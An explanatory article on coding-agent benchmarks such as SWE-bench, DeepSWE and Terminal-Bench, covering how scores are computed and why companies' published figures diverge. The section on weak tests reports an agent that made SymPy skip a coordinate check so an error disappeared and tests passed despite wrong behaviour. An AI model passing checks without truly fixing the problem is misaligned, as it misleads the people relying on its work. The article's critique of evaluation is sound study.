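# Coding-agent benchmarks: why their scores are hard to interpret and what a shared standard would have to measure

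## How a coding-agent benchmark produces a score

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read, edit and run code. A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a procedure for checking the results, and an agent's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. AI companies publish these scores under the model's name, but the scores also depend on the software around the model, the choice of tasks, the machines used, the checking procedure and chance.

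In 2023, SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) set the pattern for later coding-agent benchmarks. Its construction and one of its tasks show where the score comes from.

### From bug report to task

SWE-bench builds its tasks from GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and its history of changes in repositories. Users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. A merged pull request that resolved an issue therefore supplies most of what a benchmark task needs: a problem in a user's own words, a solution that the maintainers accepted, and often new tests that the developer wrote to check the solution.

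To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the fix, and removed candidates if the software failed to install or no test went from failing to passing. They also removed candidates whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, because even a human developer could hardly guess the function's name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

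Each task consists of the issue text, the repository as it stood just before the fix, a set of tests and the gold patch. A patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove. The gold patch is the human-written fix, which serves as the reference solution. On average, it changes 33 lines in one or two files, within a codebase of 438,000 lines. The agent receives the issue text and the old repository, but not the tests or the gold patch.

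### One task from start to finish

Forty-four of the tasks come from requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. In one of them, a user reports that a program sending an ordinary GET command receives a "404 Not Found" error. The program had stored the command as bytes, which Python displays as b'GET'. Under Python 3.4, the library kept the b and the quotation marks when it converted the bytes to text, producing a command that no server recognises.

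*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints the full record of an attempt at this task by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is the model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file by itself. It acts through a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the software that supplies the prompts and tools, carries out the model's commands and determines what it sees next. The harness in this attempt is also called SWE-agent. At every turn, the model writes some brief reasoning and one command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or, in this experiment, until the attempt has cost four dollars.

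The agent first searched for the file named in the issue. It found two copies and chose the source file over a leftover from an earlier build. The harness shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, so the agent searched for the function at fault, jumped to line 428 and inserted three lines that convert bytes to text first. It then wrote a small script that sent a request with the command b'GET' to a public test website, ran it, received the status code for success, deleted the script and submitted. The agent's environment consisted of the container (a sealed-off system with the project's software installed), its files, the machine's resources and whatever network access the evaluator allows. The script needed internet access and would have failed without it, even though the fix was sound.

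Next comes the grader, which is whatever decides if an attempt succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a written rubric, another model or a person. In SWE-bench it is a program that restores the old repository, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check that the agent has fixed the issue.
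- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check that the agent has not broken anything else.

Every test in both groups must pass. A task scores zero if even one test fails or has no result, or if the patch does not apply cleanly after an automatic repair. A median of 51 tests per task check that existing behaviour still works, but only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test, so in most tasks a single test determines whether the issue counts as fixed.

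The agent's patch passed, although it differed from the gold patch, in which the maintainers had replaced the faulty call with a helper function already in the library. Yang and colleagues judged the two changes identical in behaviour but remarked that code which ignores existing helpers may be harder to maintain. The grader ran tests instead of comparing the two patches. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) had argued that comparing an answer with a reference text cannot establish whether it works, because a vast number of different programs do the same job. Running tests avoids that problem but misses whatever the tests do not check.

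Strictly speaking, then, the system that passed was GPT-4 Turbo running inside SWE-agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The SWE-bench website accordingly keeps a full leaderboard for whole systems of any design and a separate one, "Bash Only", for comparing language models.

### The Verified subset

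Automatic filtering let through many tasks that were unfair or close to impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such cases.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or higher removed a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It then kept as many of the remaining tasks estimated to take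 over an hour as it could, and added others at random to reach 500. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 196 tasks that reviewers expected to take a developer under 15 minutes and 45 expected to take more than an hour.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best open-source harness. The same model with the same harness scored 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks. But OpenAI also found higher scores within each band of difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest, as expected if the removed tasks included impossible ones and not just hard ones.

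### From passes to a percentage

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Careful evaluators therefore run several attempts per task. If a benchmark has N tasks, and the agent passes c of its n attempts at a given task, the score is the average of the pass rates:

score = (1/N) × (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_N/n_N)

This is pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt at a task passes. Take a toy benchmark of four tasks with three attempts each:

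| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 3/3 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | 2/3 |
| C | fail | fail | pass | 1/3 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | 0/3 |

The score is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 50%. An evaluator who ran each task only once would have reported 50%, 25% or 75%, depending on which column of results they got.

Other scoring rules give different numbers for the same grid. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. For a task with c passes in n attempts, Chen and colleagues estimate it as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and then average over tasks. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no pass. When k = 1, the estimate is c/n, the pass rate in the table. In the toy benchmark, pass@2 is 67% and pass@3 is 75%, but all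 three attempts pass on only 25% of tasks.

The same gap appears in real evaluations. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on a 300-task subset, pass@1 was 17.9% and pass@6 was 32.7%. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a benchmark covering many programming languages, reports pass@1 and pass@3 from three runs of seven models on 300 tasks. Many published scores come from one attempt per task, in which case pass@1 is the fraction of tasks solved. For example, SWE-agent's headline result of 12.47% on the full benchmark means it solved 286 of 2,294 tasks.

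The formula also gives every task the same weight. On Verified, each task is worth a fifth of a point out of 100, even one that should take a developer several hours. The tasks that should take less than 15 minutes are together worth 39 points.

The construct validity of such an average is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure, in this case "coding ability". *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. About 90% are fixes that take under an hour, and 87% are bug fixes rather than new features or restructuring, according to an Amazon analysis that the paper cites. The paper concludes that a high score is strong evidence that a model can repair small, clearly described faults in well-known Python repositories, but weaker evidence of its ability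 in software engineering at large. In *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, the software developer Atharva Raykar writes that coding benchmarks in general measure something narrower than their names suggest, and that a score of 80% on SWE-bench does not mean a model will complete 80% of a programmer's requests at the first try.

### How the tests changed

Benchmarks have moved to larger tasks as models mastered the smaller ones. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 hand-written problems that each ask for one short Python function, and their best single-attempt score was 37.7%. SWE-bench sets its tasks in whole repositories, and the best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of them. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include images and for adding features.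 *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) kept the two kinds of hidden test but chose bigger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, some of them the private code of start-up companies. Terminal-Bench replaces bug reports with command-line tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), its 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems, and each has its own container, tests and reference solution. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it.

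### Who relies on the scores

Model developers use the scores in their announcements. SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in the release of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting it. Buyers read those announcements when they choose a model, and those without their own tests have little but the published scores to go on. Anthropic observes that teams with their own tests can evaluate a new model and switch to it in days, while others face weeks of trials.

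Safety teams are the third audience. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track whether its models are becoming capable of catastrophic harm and to decide what safeguards their release requires. In 2024 it listed SWE-bench among several evaluations that informed the framework's rating of "model autonomy", reasoning that a system able to do software engineering unaided is closer to acting on its own. Unlike a buyer, who loses money when a score is too high, a safety team has more to fear from a score that is too low, because it may miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI said it built SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark underestimated its models.

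### What can change while the model stays the same

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has gone through the steps of an evaluation and found choices at each one that can shift the result. Together with the cases above, they make up this list of inputs:

- The tasks. The name of a benchmark does not fix them: Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results cover 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines, and OpenAI ran 477 when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini.
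- The task description. Deng and colleagues add a list of requirements to each issue and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions to write. Without these additions the same tasks are harder.
- The harness, with its prompts, tools, memory handling and retry rules.
- The reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model spends before and between actions, and the sampling settings, which control how random its choice of words is.
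- The limits on a run, such as SWE-agent's four dollars per task or the 50 turns that Deng and colleagues allowed.
- The environment, including software versions, memory, processor time and access to the internet, where an agent may find the answer.
- The grader, whether it consists of tests, a rubric, a judging model or a person.
- The number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and the treatment of runs that crash.
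- The route to the model. Companies that host the same model can cut replies short or mishandle settings. In one of Epoch AI's trials a host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the low, medium and high versions of the model performed alike.

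## Why the scores in different companies' announcements do not line up

Every company that announces a model makes those choices for itself. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, all with published coding scores. Side by side, the scores make Muse Spark look like the best coding model, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, with Fable 5.1 far behind. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) calls the reality more complicated and complains that companies disclose very little about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling behind their scores, so numbers meant to help people compare models increasingly confuse them.

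### Four scores on DeepSWE

The main example is DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long tasks set in 91 active open-source repositories and five programming languages. SWE-bench takes its tasks from past pull requests, whereas Datacurve had its tasks written from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have been trained on them. In one task, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes, the agent must extend a small programming language called ABS so that a programmer can take every second or third item of a list by writing value[start:end:step]. DeepSWE solutions have about five and a half times as many lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent works without internet access, and a hand-written program then checks how the finished code behaves.

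Datacurve keeps a public leaderboard on which every model uses the same small harness, mini-swe-agent, and attempts the full set of tasks four times. In June 2026 the company revised how it runs and grades the tasks, producing version 1.1. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, this version keeps the same tasks and grades each patch in a clean, separate environment.

In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest of the four models on version 1.1, at 75.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. No company published all four scores. The table below shows the scores, in percent, that each company published for its own model and for rivals. It draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and takes Google's figures from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*.

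| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | – | – | 67.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | – | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.7 | – | 73.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 75.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 74.1 |

The small mismatches probably come from rounding. Datacurve's leaderboard showed Opus 5 at 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73% on 4 September, and Meta's 74.0 and 73.0 look like those whole numbers with a decimal place added. Rounding can still change the order of the models. Opus 5 is 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's table and 0.1 points behind it in OpenAI's.

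Differences this small mean little in any case. With 113 tasks, each task is worth about 0.9 points, so the gap between Gemini's 73.7% and Muse Spark's 75.4% is less than two tasks. Datacurve's own error margins are wider than that gap. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 20 June, which put Fable 5 at 70%, plus or minus four points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 67%, plus or minus six.

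Only Fable 5.1's score differs clearly from those of the other three models, and Anthropic disputes what that score means. Its staff reviewed failed attempts and found that the model had done some ambiguous tasks more thoroughly than required, for example by raising an error on invalid inputs. The work then failed hidden tests written for a single reference solution. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as programs that check behaviour and do not demand one particular implementation. The two accounts can both be true, because code that raises an extra error behaves differently from the reference solution.

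### Who ran what

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE itself and reported a score of 67.4%, averaged over five trials. Its system card does not name the harness used or include other companies' DeepSWE scores for comparison. Anthropic generally takes most of its figures for other companies' models from the developers' own publications or from public leaderboards.

Meta got its 75.4% score for Muse Spark 1.3 by running the model with mini-swe-agent at maximum reasoning effort, and copied competitors' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026). The shared harness makes the scores more comparable than most in these tables. But Datacurve had not listed Muse Spark by 4 September, and Meta gave no error margin. Customers could not have repeated the run on launch day because Meta was holding back the maximum setting for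 more safety testing. Tenten first reported the 75.4% as a third-party leaderboard result and had to correct the article. In October, Meta also reported its own score for a model called Muse Wonder. That score, 79.0%, is the highest DeepSWE score in LLM Reference's list.

Google likewise took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, according to its methodology page. The leaderboard also lists Google's own model at 74%, which supports the 73.7% Google reported. For other benchmarks, Google uses the scores its competitors reported unless it states otherwise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* sets out the same rule for an earlier model and adds that Google computed a competitor's score itself only when it could find no published one. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (May 2026) links to the leaderboards for several benchmarks, so readers can look up the conditions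 under which the scores taken from them were produced.

OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its programming interface, and it reports the highest score at any effort setting. It names no source for its rivals' DeepSWE scores, although its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 equals Anthropic's figure. Marie found that OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, also repeats three Anthropic figures in order, and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row that Marie quotes repeats four. OpenAI's page now differs from that quotation in two places. It lists 44.5% for Fable 5, which is the public leaderboard's figure, and 52.6% for Opus 5, which matches neither the leaderboard's 51.8% nor Anthropic's 52.3%. The row therefore seems to combine at least two sources, and OpenAI's page doesn't identify the source of each number.

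Marie thinks it is acceptable for a company to quote a competitor's published score. If the company names the source and the protocol is the same, quoting can even be fairer than running the competitor's model in an unfamiliar setup that nobody has tuned for it. But the company may give its new model a fresh run, the newest harness, a search for good settings and the highest effort, while quoting older, rounded or lower-effort results for its rivals. The table then looks like a single experiment, even though the models were not tested under the same conditions.

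It is harder to judge how lopsided the September tables were, because some of the rules favour competitors. Meta's general rule in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark model, was to print the more favourable of a rival's self-reported score and Meta's own reproduction. For version 1.3, according to Tenten, Meta again chose the highest comparable figure but warned that it might not have found the best settings for other companies' models. Anthropic's treatment of Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a good example of disclosing borrowed scores. Anthropic ran its own models 10 to 15 times per task, printed the public leaderboard's figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 next to its own, and stated that the 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the leaderboard and from a run in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

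FrontierCode is a clearer case of unequal conditions. The benchmark fails a patch that touches files outside the task, even if the change is correct. Anthropic noticed that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such edits, but reported its score without that instruction, which was 63.6% on the larger of the benchmark's two task sets. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message asking it to avoid unrelated clean-up and unnecessary test files, and reported 64.5%. The message resembles one that OpenAI's customers get in Codex, and OpenAI states that it did not optimise the wording for the benchmark. Still, the scores differ by only 0.9 points, and only GPT-6 Astra had advice that bears directly on the grading rule.

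### The same model with different scores

The same model can score very differently on the same benchmark in different companies' tables. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests office work rather than programming. An agent must carry out a business task, such as updating customer records, across dozens of simulated apps. Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% on it in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% in Anthropic's table, 18.1% in OpenAI's and 46.7% in Meta's.

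Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks that developers never see. The leaderboard counts a task as passed only if every check on the simulated apps succeeds. Meta's table doesn't show which tasks or scoring rule it used. An easier public task set or partial credit could produce a gap like this, but that is a guess. Marie also lists a different revision of the benchmark, different tools and different budgets as possible causes.

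Comparing scores across two companies' tables can give a different ranking from comparing scores within each table. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, so Muse Spark seems to be about eight points ahead. But Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Opus 5, at 26.9%, is far behind Astra in OpenAI's, which suggests that Astra is ahead. The comparisons within each table deserve more trust here because the scores in a table at least appear to share a scale.

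Companies have published three different scores for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In this case, the companies explain most of the difference. Anthropic reported 75.4% on the August version of the tasks, with its own fixes to the setup and grading, and warned that the result was not directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI reported 70.2% on a subset of tasks that need no internet, run by the benchmark's creators under official settings, and said it had deliberately avoided Anthropic's modified version. Meta reported 68.3%. Google, according to Marie, copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement.

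The version of a benchmark can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports a score of 90.8% for the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same model scores 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and emphasizes areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, so it is effectively a different and much harder test. Gemini's reported score also varies within version 2.1. IntuitionLabs cites 81.3% from the independent testing company Vals AI, more than nine points below Google's figure.

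DeepSWE scores can also be hard to compare, even though the benchmark has a common harness. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0* records that xAI reported a score for Grok 4.5 from runs in which each company's model used that company's own harness. That score is not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, because the harness alone can change a score by several points.

Safeguards can also change a model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%. When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it let an older Claude model take over any task that the safeguards refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% if the tasks the older model completed count as passes and 79.03% if they count as failures. A company choosing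 the model for ordinary use might reasonably prefer the higher score, because customers can set up the same fallback. Neither score quite measures what Fable 5.1 itself can do, because the higher one includes another model's work and the lower one treats refusals as inability.

### Benchmarks that only their owners can run

All the scores so far come from benchmarks with a name and an owner outside the company that is selling the model. Companies also report results on tests of their own. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, who wants every published score to come with an audit trail, collects three examples:

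- OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and nothing about what the tasks were or who had checked them.
- Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 with scores on an internal test of autonomous coding. It compared the model only with its own predecessor and warned that the results might not reflect how many tokens, the units of text a model processes, it would use in interactive coding.
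- Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, put its own CursorBench at the top of its announcement of Composer 2.5, a coding model, in May 2026.

Ganhotra objects that nobody outside these companies can check any of the numbers. This objection fully applies to Expert-SWE. A rise of 4.6 points from one OpenAI model to the next is evidence of progress on something, but outsiders cannot tell what. They also cannot rule out that the company developed the model with those tasks in mind.

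Whether CursorBench is an independent test depends on whose model is being tested. Its tasks come from Cursor's own programmers and customers, and the agents work in the same harness that Cursor's customers use. Cursor is evaluating its own model when it tests Composer, but it was an outside party when it tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Cursor measured all the scores and costs independently. Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks behind those scores.

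The September announcements contain more internal tests, and the companies disclose different amounts about them. OpenAI ran two of Anthropic's models on its "Internal Database Migration Tasks", where GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. That is more informative than Expert-SWE, though OpenAI left the columns for Opus 5 and Gemini blank. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a success rate above 70% on an internal test of finding security flaws in 20 programming languages, and compares the result only with Google's earlier models. Meta published an internal index of how well agents follow instructions, on which its own model scored 57.8, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 and Opus 5 at 59.1.

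Secrecy also has a use, because tasks and solutions posted on the internet can end up in training data, and scores may then rise without any gain in ability. The private half of AutomationBench exists for this reason. But this protection requires only that model developers not see the tasks, and a company that writes its own test for its own model does not meet that condition. AutomationBench does, because the tasks belong to Zapier and several companies' models are scored on them on one leaderboard. A company could also disclose the number of tasks, where they came from, who reviewed them, the harness, and what rivals scored without giving away any answers.

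### Choosing which rows to print

Even accurate scores can mislead if a company picks the tests after seeing the results. Companies had many tests to choose from for their September launches. The next table lists the main coding benchmarks and the score each company published for its new model. Anthropic's figures marked with an asterisk appear in its system card but not in its announcement. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) lists the seven rows in the announcement.

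| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.4%* | 73.7% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 19.1% | – | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – | 90.8% | 88.8% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 81.2%* | 61.6% | – | – |
| SWE-Atlas | – | 51.9% | 59.4% | – |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 63.6%* | – | – | 64.5% |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | 73.4% | – | – | – |
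| FrontierSWE v2 (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.57* | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | – | – | – | 63.9% |

The announcements have no coding benchmark in common, because DeepSWE is the only one with a score in every column and Anthropic left it out of its announcement. Some rows may also contain scores for different tests. For example, Meta's SWE-Atlas score is for the part with questions about a codebase, while Google does not specify a part in its guide.

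Companies can have good reasons for reporting different benchmarks or different versions of the same one. A benchmark no longer separates strong models once their scores approach its ceiling. According to Ganhotra, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three strongest models in Meta's table score between 86.7% and 88.8%, whereas the six models in OpenAI's table range from 19.1% to 57.9% on version 4.0. A company that moves to the newer version learns more about its model, but its scores can no longer be compared with those of companies that have not moved. Companies also build models for different purposes, and Google had reason to emphasize cost when it sold a small, cheap model.

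The same freedom allows a company to select the rows it wins, and a short calculation shows how much that can do. Suppose two models are equally able, and a fair coin decides which of them leads on each of ten independent benchmarks. The chance that a given model leads on at least three is

1 − (C(10, 0) + C(10, 1) + C(10, 2)) / 2¹⁰ = 1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1024 = 968/1024,

or about 95%. Its developer can then publish a table of three benchmarks with its model on top of each. The rival can usually do the same: the chance that both lead on at least three is 912/1024, about 89%. If the developer had to name three benchmarks before running them, its chance of winning all three would be one in eight. A somewhat weaker model benefits too. If it has only a 40% chance of leading on each benchmark, it still leads on three or more with a probability of 83%.

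A model that does well on one coding benchmark tends to do well on others, so real benchmarks are not independent. If all ten always agreed, each of two equal models would have a 50% chance of leading on all of them and would otherwise lead on none. For close rivals, the chance of leading on at least one benchmark lies between 50% and the figure for independent benchmarks. That chance grows with the number of benchmarks available, which gives a developer more room to select favorable results unless it commits to a list in advance.

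Anthropic's announcement fits the pattern, though this does not prove intent. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 in all seven rows that Zeeb lists. In the system card, older Claude models beat Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and two variants of SWE-bench, and in OpenAI's table, both Opus 5 and Fable 5 beat it on DeepSWE. The announcement omits all of these tests, but it also omits SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierSWE v2, on which Fable 5.1 did better than its predecessors. Anthropic did publish the unfavourable FrontierCode and SWE-bench scores in the system card.

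OpenAI's table includes some benchmarks on which its model lost. GPT-6 Astra trails Fable 5 on both FrontierCode task sets, and trails both Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a combined coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The choice of competing models also matters. The table omits Muse Spark 1.3, whose 75.4% on DeepSWE would have taken first place from Astra. That score was unlisted and came from a setting that nobody could yet buy, so leaving it out is defensible, but OpenAI gives no reason. Meta compared Muse Spark with Opus 5 but not with Fable 5.1, which had come out the day before.

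Developers can also select which scores to publish in the first place. The best-known evidence concerns chat rather than coding. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be on average about two standard errors above the true value.

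LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that it had published its policy on pre-release testing, that it tried to honour every developer's requests, and that one company's decision to submit more models than another did not make the process unfair. It also defended leaving unreleased models off the public list, because users could not try them. Even with equal access, though, a developer that tests more versions has more chances of a lucky score. New votes after the release would shrink that advantage, because luck in the private test does not carry over to them.

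Coding announcements usually have no such second round. OpenAI states that it reports the highest score at any effort setting, which is a mild form of the same selection. Because each setting's score has some noise, the highest of several tends to be a little too high. None of the four September announcements disclosed how many unreleased versions of a coding model the company tested, or on how many benchmarks.

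## Tasks and tests that misjudge the code

Even if every company ran the same benchmarks under the same conditions, the scores would still depend on how well the grader distinguishes correct code from incorrect code. A grader can fail a correct solution (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false acceptance). Benchmarks built from pull requests are prone to both mistakes because the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to consider other solutions.

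### How correct code fails

Some tests depend on a detail that is missing from the task description. In pylint-4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified, a user asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developer who made the change put part of the work into a new function called get_annotation. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before the tests check any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks of this kind, but both their filter and the reviewers who selected SWE-bench Verified missed this one.

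Other tests check behaviour that nobody asked the agent for. The task sympy-18199 concerns a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) in the mathematics library SymPy. The issue reports that the function leaves out the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request fixed this fault and two others, and the benchmark's tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the fix described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

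The task description can also mislead. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a security scanner has to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions told the agent to keep names exactly as the system returned them, but the hidden test fed in an application folder called Sample.app and accepted only "Sample". The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (February 2026) describes a worse case. The developers of flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. The developers later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent that implements the operator properly fails.

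Sometimes the test software is unreliable. The gold patch is correct by definition, so a failure means the tests or the environment are at fault. Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports ten runs of the gold patches on all 500 Verified tasks. An average of 492.8 passed per run. Seven tasks failed every time, and two failed once each.

A rubric can be as arbitrary as a test. Senior SWE-Bench gives its highest grade, "tasteful", only to changes less than twice as long as the reference solution. In one task the reference replaces a single line, which counts as two (one removed, one added), so the limit is three lines. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote what appears to be the same code but spread it over several lines for readability, and failed. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, Luu calls this absurd and objects more generally to grading a continuous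 quantity such as length as pass or fail.

### How wrong code passes

Weak tests let through code that only seems to work. In sympy-22714, SymPy wrongly raises an error about imaginary coordinates when a user creates an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. One agent changed the code to skip the check whenever evaluation is off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points that have imaginary coordinates.

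SWE-bench Verified checks a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-tested passing patches from three agents with each project's complete set of developer tests. Of these patches, 7.8% failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that the developers' tests would miss. They had a language model compare each accepted patch with the gold patch and try to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch can behave differently from the gold patch without being wrong, especially where the issue leaves a choice open, so they examined 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. Extrapolating from these, they estimated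 that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were about six points too high.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to strengthen a benchmark's tests. The models first wrote tests for the untested code around each fix. They then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch those patches. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 leading agents, about one in five, and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average.

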